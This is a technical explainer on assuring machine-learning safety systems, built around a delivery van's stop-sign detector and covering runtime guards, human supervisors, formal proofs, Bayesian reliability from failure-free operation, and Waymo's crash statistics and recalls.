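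Testers can measure how well the simulator matches the road by comparing paired images. They photograph a real sign from a known position, recreate the scene in the simulator and run the detector on both images. They should then compare the results sign by sign. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 1,000 signs on the road and 40 in the simulator, but only ten signs are missed in both. The miss rates are identical, yet the simulator failed to predict three-quarters of the real misses. A developer who used it to decide which signs need attention would mostly work on signs the detector already finds on the road.

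The number of real tests also limits the claims that simulation can support. Suppose the detector finds 3,000 signs in the simulator and then finds all of them on the road too. By the rule of three, it might still miss on the road one in 1,000 of the signs that it finds in simulation, perhaps because the simulator does not reproduce glare on a scratched lens. Three million simulated tests without a miss would therefore not justify a claim that the detector misses only one sign in a million on the road. The developer would need further evidence that the simulator reproduces everything that could cause a miss.

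### Testing the version that runs in the van

Developers usually train and test a model on a powerful computer, then compress it to run on a smaller one. In AMLAS's example, the developers build the detector with the TensorFlow software library, but the van needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite, which stores the weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developers to repeat the verification tests on the van's hardware.

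Rounding can make a network fail to behave as proved. If the tiny network's computer could store only multiples of 0.2 and rounded 0.3 down to 0.2, the lowest score would fall from 0.1 to zero, and the network would no longer report every sign it was proved to report.

Compression can greatly increase a detector's miss rate while barely changing its accuracy. Suppose the original detector misses two of 12,600 signs, just few enough to show that it meets its limit of one miss in 2,000, and the compressed version misses eight. Accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points, but the miss rate quadruples and its upper bound rises to about one in 870, so the developer can no longer claim that the detector meets its limit.

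Even without compression, the same network can give different answers on different computers. Computers round their results, so the precision and order of the operations matter. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a correct proof about the ideal network, computed without rounding, may therefore not hold for the network as it actually runs. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the outcome when a score is close to the threshold, and an attacker could design a network to exploit them.

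Processing speed also affects the result. The van's detector has to report a sign in three of five consecutive frames to confirm it. If the test computer processes ten frames a second and the van's computer only five, the fifth frame comes 0.8 seconds after the first on the van, compared with 0.4 seconds in the test. At 50 km/h, the van travels 5.6 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds, so a detector that confirmed a sign 70 metres away in the laboratory may confirm it at about 64 metres on the road, after the deadline.

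## Guards, fallbacks and human supervisors around the model

Testing can support a claim that the van's detector misses fewer than one stop sign in 2,000, but the van as a whole may miss no more than one in 100,000. Other parts of the system therefore have to catch nearly all of the detector's misses. Engineers have to decide how much evidence to gather about the model and how much about the mechanisms around it.

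### How far to rely on the model

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches. Under the trustworthiness approach, engineers look for evidence that the model itself is reliable. Under the dependability approach, they assume little about the model and rely on simpler guards around it.

The main argument for the dependability approach is that engineers can understand a simple guard almost completely. The evidence for the guard also remains valid when the developer retrains the model, provided the guard doesn't use the model's output to perceive its surroundings. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system and autopilot can detect when it is about to leave and turn it back. Owners can sometimes change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track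 instead of among pedestrians. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls such guards the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced flight controllers.

The argument for the trustworthiness approach is that simple guards cover few hazards and act crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions, the kind a van risks when it drives through a stop sign. A good perception model can also recognise danger earlier, so the vehicle can slow gently.

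Most real systems need a reliable model as well as a guard, because a guard is tolerable only if it rarely has to act. If a van meets five stop signs an hour and misses one in ten, its guard has to brake hard every two hours. If it misses one in 2,000, the guard has to act only once in 400 hours. Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it leaves its normal operating range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. The limitation system doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, since every shutdown it prevents saves disruption and money.

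### A checker and a fallback for the van

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a design in which a main system proposes how the vehicle should move and a checker evaluates the proposal. A selector then approves it, rejects it or switches to a fallback. For the delivery van's stop signs, the parts might look like this:

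| Part | Input | Output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Camera images | Stop signs and a proposed speed | 0.1 seconds |
| Checker | Speed, position, air temperature and a map of stop lines | Approval or rejection | 0.1 seconds |
| Fallback | Speed and distance to the line | A braking command | Brakes respond within 0.3 seconds |

Each time it runs, the checker calculates whether the van could wait another 0.1 seconds before braking and still stop at the next line on the map. If so, the selector forwards the model's proposal. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback, and the model cannot regain it. In the safe state, the van is stopped at the line with its warning lights on, and it stays there until a remote operator releases it.

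On a dry road, the van can slow by 6 metres per second each second, so it needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It travels another four metres before the brakes respond and one or two while waiting for the next check, so the fallback has to take over about 22 metres from the line. If the satellite position can be wrong by five metres, that distance becomes 27 metres.

On ice, the same calculation gives 70 metres even with no position error. The detector's deadline is 68 metres, so the guard would override a detector that was working as specified. The owner could avoid this by limiting the van to 30 km/h near freezing, because 27 metres would be enough at that speed.

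A stationary van can be unsafe, for example on a level crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers have to find a safe state that keeps it moving.

### A guard on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on a modified F-16. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn. During flight, the software keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft began the turn now, and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

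fallback's share = e^(−β × margin)

command = (1 − fallback's share) × pilot's command + fallback's share × fallback's command

The constant β sets how late and how sharply the guard takes over. If β is 1, the fallback contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 3, half at a margin of 0.7, and all of it at a margin of zero. The pilot therefore feels a gradual push instead of a sudden loss of control.

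Singletary and colleagues ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, with a pilot trying to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the guard kept the aircraft between those altitudes. They count all 14 tests as successes.

In another test, the guard had to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g. It never commanded a load outside those limits, but the measured load overshot them by fractions of a g. The guard's mathematical guarantee applied to simplified equations in which the load never overshoots the command. A designer can allow for this difference by setting the software's limits slightly inside the real ones.

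Fourteen successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests had been a random sample of flights, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The main controller was a human pilot, and an AI pilot might push against the limits in ways a person would not. Still, the tests show that this kind of guard can work on a real aircraft at its limits.

### Guards that have to perceive the world

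The jet's guard needs only the aircraft's own motion and position, and the van's also needs a map. But a map doesn't show a child about to run into the road, so a guard against hitting children has to detect them, probably with another learned model.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated parking system whose emergency brake operates when a learned object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance. Even if the software that applies the brake is flawless, it will not respond to a pedestrian the detector has missed.

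Developers can give the guard its own sensors and a separately trained model. But if the two models give different answers about whether there is a child in the road, the van must either brake every time, which causes false alarms, or use a rule for merging the two reports. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of a bad rule with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, depending partly on which sensor it prioritised, and never correctly predicted her path.

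Bloomfield and Rushby call this an especially poor way of combining sensors, but they say nobody knows how to assure the better methods. They would use the second model to reduce the number of emergencies and put a conventional guard beneath it. Since one conventional guard can't suit every road, they propose several, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic. Another assured component would have to recognise the conditions and select the right guard.

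### When one cause defeats both

Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 decisions and the guard catches 95% of its failures. In 100,000 decisions, the model fails 100 times, and if the guard's failures are independent of the model's, five get through:

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000

Now suppose that a fifth of the model's failures have a cause that also blinds the guard, such as mud on a lens they share. The guard catches none of those 20 failures and 95% of the other 80:

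0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.00024, or 24 in 100,000

Engineers call these common-cause failures. Here they let almost five times as many failures through, and improving the guard hardly helps. The table shows how many failures get through in 100,000 decisions.

| Model failures that also blind the guard | Guard catches 95% of the rest | Guard catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
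| One in 20 | 10 | 6 |
| One in five | 24 | 21 |

When a fifth of the failures are common to the model and the guard, the developer would gain far more by giving the guard its own lens than by raising its catch rate to 99%. Less obvious common causes of failure include a shared power supply, a shared software library, and training images labelled by the same people following the same mistaken instructions.

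A separate design does not make failures independent, because some situations are difficult for any system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, an event they doubt any training set would have included. They also reject the common argument that two systems, each failing once in 10,000 demands, will fail together only once in 100 million. Confirming that rate directly would take 300 million demands without a joint failure, by the rule of three.

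Testers who create the failures themselves can easily overlook causes that affect both the model and its guard. If they delete detections at random from recordings of clear days, the guard may catch 95% of the deletions. On the road, it would catch only 76% of the model's failures, because those cluster in mud and fog. In a demonstration from the Assured Autonomy research project, monitors intervened when a learned component in Boeing's automated taxiing system had a defect. The defect was simulated, so the demonstration shows that the guard can work, but not how often it would catch the component's natural failures.

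### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the guard that shares a fifth of the model's failures also brakes needlessly in 1% of the decisions the model gets right. In 100,000 decisions, it makes 76 useful interventions and 999 needless ones, so 93% of its interventions are false alarms.

If one failure to stop in 100 leads to a collision, as in the van's safety calculation, the 76 useful interventions prevent 0.76 collisions. If one needless emergency stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the 999 needless stops cause about one. The guard then causes more collisions than it prevents, although those it prevents may be more serious. To reduce the total number of collisions, it must brake needlessly in less than about 0.76% of the model's correct decisions.

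Designers can reduce false alarms by making the guard act later. The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system takes over only after a human pilot would have reacted, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. Waiting reduces interference with the pilot's mission but leaves less room for error in the system's calculations.

False alarms are hard to count in service because, when the guard brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented one. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, for example by replaying the recorded situation in a simulator. The result depends partly on how the other drivers in the simulator behave.

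The log must also distinguish misses from false alarms. In Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log, the checker makes 50,000 decisions, with two misses and two false alarms. Its accuracy is 99.992%, but if only 50 of those decisions called for an intervention, it missed 4% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 12%. Readers could not work this out from a log that recorded only "four errors", and Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such data can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

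### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of guard checks whether an input resembles the data on which the developer trained and tested the model. Without this check, a classifier will usually give an answer even when the image is very strange, as two of the DeepCert networks did when given a blank image.

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm when the model's confidence is low, but models can be confident and wrong. Other detectors compare the network's internal activity with its activity on training images, or run several models and check whether they disagree. Each method produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which, for example, a self-driving van slows down or hands over control.

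Researchers often report a detector's false alarm rate at the threshold where it catches 95% of unfamiliar images. A detector can be useless on the road even if that rate sounds low. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones, it will raise about 500 false alarms for each correct one. The 95% also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test. A detector that reliably flags cartoons and photographs of furniture may not flag a stop sign with a sticker on it.

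Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar limit in systems that predict what their sensors will report next and treat a large prediction error as a surprise. If such a system cannot detect white lorries against clouds, it both predicts and senses a road without a lorry, so the prediction error stays small until the collision.

Developers can instead measure the conditions directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine readings of light, fog, rain and speed into a running estimate of how far to rely on the parking system's object detector. A fog sensor doesn't need to recognise objects, so it avoids part of the problem with guards that rely on perception. But somebody still has to set the limits, and people should check any that a computer derives from simulations. The paper's own example, as printed, includes rules that an engineer should reject whatever the simulation data behind them.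 One rule puts speeds above 44 km/h outside the operating domain, while another, for the same lighting, allows speeds above 57 km/h if rain is below 1.84 cm an hour. In heavier rain, the car may drive that fast only when visibility is *worse* than about 2.6 km.

All these detectors look for a sudden departure from familiar conditions. Changes that build up over weeks or months need separate monitoring.

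### A person as the safeguard

Developers often name a human supervisor as the final safeguard without evidence that the person can do the job. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) warn that systems often break down because of mistaken assumptions about how people will interact with them. They want developers to document the evidence for each assumption and keep checking it while the system is in use.

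For the van, the remote operator matters most at a temporary stop sign that is missing from the map, because the checker cannot catch the model's failure there. Suppose the van is travelling at 50 km/h and normally slows by 2 metres per second each second, so that it starts to brake 52 metres from the line. The operator cannot tell that anything is wrong until the van passes that point without slowing. On a dry road, emergency braking has to begin at least 20 metres from the line, and the van covers the 32 metres between these points in 2.3 seconds. If the video link has a delay of 0.3 seconds, the operator has two seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and press the button. On ice, emergency braking has to begin 68 metres from the line, which is before the operator can tell that anything is wrong.

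Workload makes this harder. An operator who watches ten vans sees them approach 50 stop signs an hour, sometimes two at once. If the detector misses one sign in 2,000, the operator will see a miss about once in a 40-hour working week. After several months in which the van or its guard has dealt with nearly everything, the operator may reasonably expect it to deal with the next sign. This over-reliance grows as the model improves, so evidence about an operator's performance with an early, unreliable version doesn't apply to a later one.

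An owner could test the operators by staging failures without warning during ordinary shifts, on a closed course or in a realistic simulator. By the rule of three, 30 staged failures without a miss would support a claim that operators miss fewer than 10%. Waiting for 30 real failures would take about 1,200 hours. Staging one every hour would be quicker, but it would keep the operators unnaturally alert, so the results would overstate how well they perform. The trial should therefore include long uneventful shifts and several operators, each supervising as many vans as they will in service. It should record the spread of reaction times as well as misses, because operators who average 1.5 seconds may still take four seconds in one case out of ten.

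The records should also include needless interventions and occasions when the operator rightly did nothing. Salako and Muhammad describe a large US field trial of warning systems in connected vehicles that used similar categories. The trial recorded data ten times a second with matching video, and analysts later sorted the events into valid warnings, false warnings, missed warnings and cases where the system correctly gave no warning.

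A human supervisor can also fail for the same reason as the machine. If the operator watches through the van's own camera, mud on the lens hides the sign from both. In a more extreme case, Singletary and colleagues note that hard manoeuvres can leave a fighter pilot disoriented or unconscious just when the aircraft may be heading for the ground. The F-16 therefore has an automatic system that protects the pilot by levelling the wings and pulling up.

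### Proving the conventional code correct

The van's checker, selector and fallback are conventional programs, and so is the software that decodes images for the model. Proving properties of such code used to take experts years, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

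The team started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. They turned each test's expected result into a mathematical statement about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and every input under 64 MB, and took a few weeks. The proofs show that each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A small, separate program, the kernel of the Rocq proof checker, verified every step, so nobody has to rely on Claude's reasoning.

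The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The report also says Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs make the program write beyond the memory set aside for them.

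For the van, such proofs could remove a cause of failure shared by the model and the guard. If both use the same image decoder, one malformed image could crash both, and a proof could rule that out. Now that proofs take less work, developers also have less reason to keep guards crude. A checker that allows for slopes, wet leaves and a heavy load has more code to verify than one with a fixed braking distance, but verifying it may now be practical.

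According to EconoTimes, the guarantees apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The van's computer may use another type of processor and run several tasks at once. Other work is extending verification to more processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs. The proof covers the compiled program, so engineers don't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

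A proof that code won't crash also doesn't establish that it does the right thing, since a checker that approved every proposal could pass. The developer has to state and prove a stronger property, such as that the checker never approves a proposal that would leave the van unable to stop at the next line on the map. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. If the map omits a stop sign, the van can drive through it even though the checker meets its specification.

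## How much confidence failure-free operation supports

Laboratory tests cover the situations somebody thought to include. Trial operation adds situations that nobody listed, and situations arise about as often as they will in service, so testers don't have to weight the results. A trial also tests the whole system, including the guard, the remote operators and the mechanic who cleans the lens. But a trial of realistic length provides little evidence about very rare failures unless assessors can combine it with other knowledge.

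### What a clean record shows on its own

The rule of three turns a run of clean tests into an upper bound on the failure rate. An owner deciding whether to extend a trial may want to know something else, namely the chance that the system will get through the next period without a failure. Suppose the system has run for n hours without one, and the owner had no reason beforehand to think any failure rate more plausible than another. At a rate of λ failures an hour, the chance of n clean hours is e^(−λn), so the clean run makes high rates less plausible. Averaging over all rates, weighted by how plausible they now are, gives:

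chance of another m clean hours = n ÷ (n + m)

A van that has driven 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of driving another 1,000 without one, but only a 1 in 11 chance of driving another 10,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testing alone cannot show that a system meets aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers would need a billion hours without failure, or around 115,000 years, just to have even odds of another billion. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than a century.

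### Adding what the assessor already believes

Assessors can certify aircraft because they have evidence besides failure-free operation, such as design reviews. Bayesian inference can combine the two, but it normally requires assessors to state how plausible every possible failure rate was before the trial. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that assessors who must supply this much detail will add assumptions they can't justify. Those assumptions can determine the result when failures are rare.

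In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and calculates the worst result compatible with them. For example, an assessor might be 95% sure that a van's software contains no dangerous fault. After the van drives n hours without failure, the assessor wants to know the chance that it will drive another 10n hours without failure.

1. If there is no dangerous fault, the software never fails dangerously, however long it runs. This possibility starts with a weight of 0.95.
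2. If there is a fault, the assessor assumes nothing about how often it causes a failure. Call the chance that it stays hidden for the first n hours s. The chance that it stays hidden for all 11n hours is s¹¹.
3. The chance of another 10n clean hours, given the first n, is the chance of 11n clean hours divided by the chance of n:

   (0.95 + 0.05 × s¹¹) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × s)

4. The assessor tries every value of s between 0 and 1 and reports the lowest result. It occurs when s is about 0.78, and it is 96.4%.

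For any prior confidence p and any future period m, the formula is:

worst-case chance = lowest value of (p + (1 − p) × s^((n+m)/n)) ÷ (p + (1 − p) × s)

The table shows why the worst fault is a moderately rare one, using a trial of 1,000 hours.

| Average time between failures, if there is a fault | Chance that the trial misses the fault | Chance of 10,000 more clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 0.7% | 99.96% |
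| 1,000 hours | 37% | 98.1% |
| 4,000 hours | 78% | 96.4% |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 99.5% |

The trial would almost certainly have exposed a frequent fault, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden for the next 10,000 hours too. A fault that causes a failure every 4,000 hours is likely to go undetected in the trial and then appear in service.

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise this kind of result as a tenfold multiplier, since n clean hours support a prediction about the next 10n. But most of the 96.4% comes from the assessor's initial belief. The assessor was 95% sure before the trial that nothing could go wrong, so the worst-case chance of 10n clean hours was already 95%. The trial cut the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 10n hours only from 5% to 3.6%, though it cut the chance for the next n hours to 1.3%. After the same trial, an assessor who started only 50% sure could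 claim no more than a 60% chance of another 10n clean hours.

### When the trial includes a failure

A single dangerous failure reduces the worst-case chance to zero. The failure proves that a fault exists, and the assessor assumed nothing about how bad a fault could be, so the worst case is software that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, argue that this apparently absurd result accurately reflects how little the assessor had established. To avoid it, the assessor needs evidence before the trial that even a version with faults would rarely fail.

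Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix made no difference than to restart the count from zero, as developers are often tempted to do. In one of their examples, an assessor wants a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor considered every failure probability equally plausible beforehand, that takes 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total with one failure. An assessor who commits to only part of that belief, and assumes the worst case for the rest, needs 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 with one.

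### Whether a learned model can earn the prior

Traditional assurance gives reasons to believe that code has no dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can give such reasons for a trained network, and they conclude that this method may not apply to systems built on one. Taken literally, the claim of no dangerous fault is false for a stop-sign detector, which will miss some signs however well the developer trains it.

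The opposing view is that an assessor can start from a weaker belief. In their 2026 paper on operating logs, Salako and Muhammad assume that the model is imperfect and ask how sure the assessor is that the model's failure rate meets a target. They list independent tests, robustness analyses, development records and experience with comparable systems as grounds for this belief. Structured interviews can help experts turn this evidence into a probability, as they did in US studies of nuclear risk.

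Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the assessor's initial belief on the simpler safety mechanisms around the model. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers in 2013. Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who begins 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who begins 10% sure needs 476 million.

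The reduction to 69 million miles is justified only if the 90% prior confidence is sound. Zhao and colleagues would base such a figure on the proportion of similar systems passing similar checks that turned out to have no safety faults. Conventional protection systems have some record of this kind, but learned driving systems have little. For the van, high prior confidence looks achievable for the checker that stops it at mapped stop lines, but not for a guard that has to detect children. An owner should therefore ask for the calculation to be repeated with a sceptic's prior, and should be wary if the conclusion changes.

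Even this method may not help with extreme targets. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the same method, concludes that the other evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs before the road tests began.

### Releasing the system in stages

A new system doesn't need a billion hours' worth of confidence on its first day, because few units will be in use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a first year in which the whole fleet runs for 100,000 hours. With a strong prior and the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 clean test hours are enough to support it. If that year is also clean, its record supports a larger fleet in the next. For vans that each drive 2,000 hours a year, the stages might be:

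| Clean hours so far | Hours the record supports next | Vans for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 110,000 | 1.1 million | 550 |
| 1.21 million | 12.1 million | 6,050 |

Each stage has a worst-case chance of failure of 3.6%. These chances don't add up indefinitely, because the total can't exceed the 5% chance that there was a fault to begin with.

Staging also limits the harm if the prior was wrong. If a fault causes a failure every 40,000 hours, and the owner needs a month after the first failure to find the cause and withdraw the vans, a fleet of 500 would have two more failures on average in that month, compared with 0.2 for a fleet of 50.

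In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept releasing a vehicle while its safety is still uncertain, provided that its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from the road can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty aggressively. Their proposal is realistic about what developers can prove in advance, but it exposes the public to part of the uncertainty. It therefore depends on the owner noticing failures, including those that hurt nobody, and on a prior commitment to stop if they occur, which rules out expanding the fleet on a fixed schedule regardless of failures.

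Each stage must also resemble the next, and moving to a new town or a new version needs a separate argument. Even in one town, 10,000 clean hours in summer are little evidence of how the system will perform in winter. The calculation assumes that hours are independent, but good conditions tend to last. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, if the assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as the clean run gets longer. A very long clean run could mean that the system is good, or that conditions have been easy all along.

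### Logs that don't record the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad found that when a checker's log doesn't separate missed dangers from needless braking, a cautious calculation allows for the missing detail only while there are no failures.

In their example, the assessor starts 90% sure that a checker fails in no more than about one in nine billion decisions. The checker then fails once, after about 900 billion failure-free decisions. To restore 95% confidence in the original claim, the assessor needs about ten billion more failure-free decisions if the log omits the type, but about ten trillion if the log includes it. If 3,000 vans each made ten decisions a second without a break, that would take about four days in the first case and more than ten years in the second.

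The type matters because a good checker might brake needlessly now and then but almost never miss a danger. A logged miss therefore counts heavily against the claim that the checker is good, whereas a failure logged without its type could be a false alarm from a good checker. Even the ten trillion figure holds only if the assessor has evidence that each type of failure has at least some minimal probability. Without this evidence, no number of clean decisions restores the confidence.

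The numbers are illustrative, and decisions a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. Still, an assessor with an incomplete log has a practical remedy, which is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and report the lowest result. Two failures, for example, could be two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost RAND's 275 million, but passing that number would not be enough to give the confidence RAND calculated, because the calculation assumes an unchanging vehicle and no fatalities. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them would leave too few for each release, and it doesn't report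 fatal crashes separately.

Waymo compares its crashes, as reported to the federal regulator, with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers only surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

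| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169.

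Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer crashes. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers over 222 billion miles. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two Waymo crashes.

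### Objections to the comparison

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Both still find fewer injury crashes for Waymo, by 90% and 76% respectively, so it is more certain that Waymo's crash rate is lower than how much lower it is.

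Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average does not make a vehicle "safe". A comparison with professional taxi drivers would be more demanding, but Waymo says no public data exist for one. Drivers of newer cars are another possible benchmark. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference.

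Some of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo's cars sometimes driving empty. In 31 of its 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag deployment figures show a similar reduction.

The quality of the data limits every outside check. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and they found redacted accounts and vague phrases such as "minor damage". They could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company that files reports, but it doesn't show how often any of them crash.

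Fatal crashes remain the weakest part of the evidence. Teoh and colleagues found none for Waymo, but at the human rate in their data, only about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. An average driver would have none over that distance about a third of the time. Waymo considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant result. At the same human rate, though, about six fatal crashes would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and an average driver would have one or none less than 2% of the time. The number of fatal crashes over that distance would therefore be informative, and Waymo should publish it.

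### What the crash rates missed

Several recent problems hardly show up in these statistics. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled its software, although it had no remedy ready and reported no collisions. Waymo's crash comparisons leave out freeways, so even an excellent result on surface streets was no evidence of how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

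Waymo issued another recall at the same time, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 4,488 recalled vehicles. Two federal agencies are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Teoh and colleagues describe the child's injuries as minor.

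Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company said it had fully deployed a fix by November 17, 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began to examine a year later whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the November date. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem. Total mileage cannot show whether the fix works either, since most miles include no stopped school bus. An owner has to count the stopped school buses that the cars meet and apply the rule of three to those encounters.

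## Arranging the evidence in an assurance case and looking for its weak points

By the time the van is ready for release, its developer may have test reports, data logs, proofs about the checker and a record of clean trial hours. The owner still has to decide whether this evidence justifies the claim about stop signs. In an assurance case, the developer links each piece of evidence to the part of the claim it supports, so reviewers can see which parts have weak support or none.

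### Building the case from the top

An assurance case starts with a top claim, whose wording depends on who makes it. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a supplier makes claims about a component, a manufacturer about the intended use of the whole system, and an operating company about its own particular use. The detector's supplier might claim fewer than one missed sign in 2,000, and the fleet's owner fewer than one failure to stop in 100,000 in a named town. The owner's case can build on the supplier's if their assumptions match. For example, if the supplier assumed a clean lens, the owner needs evidence that somebody cleans it.

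The team then writes down the assumptions and the context, such as the software version and operating domain. They split the top claim into sub-claims, and split those again, until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle.

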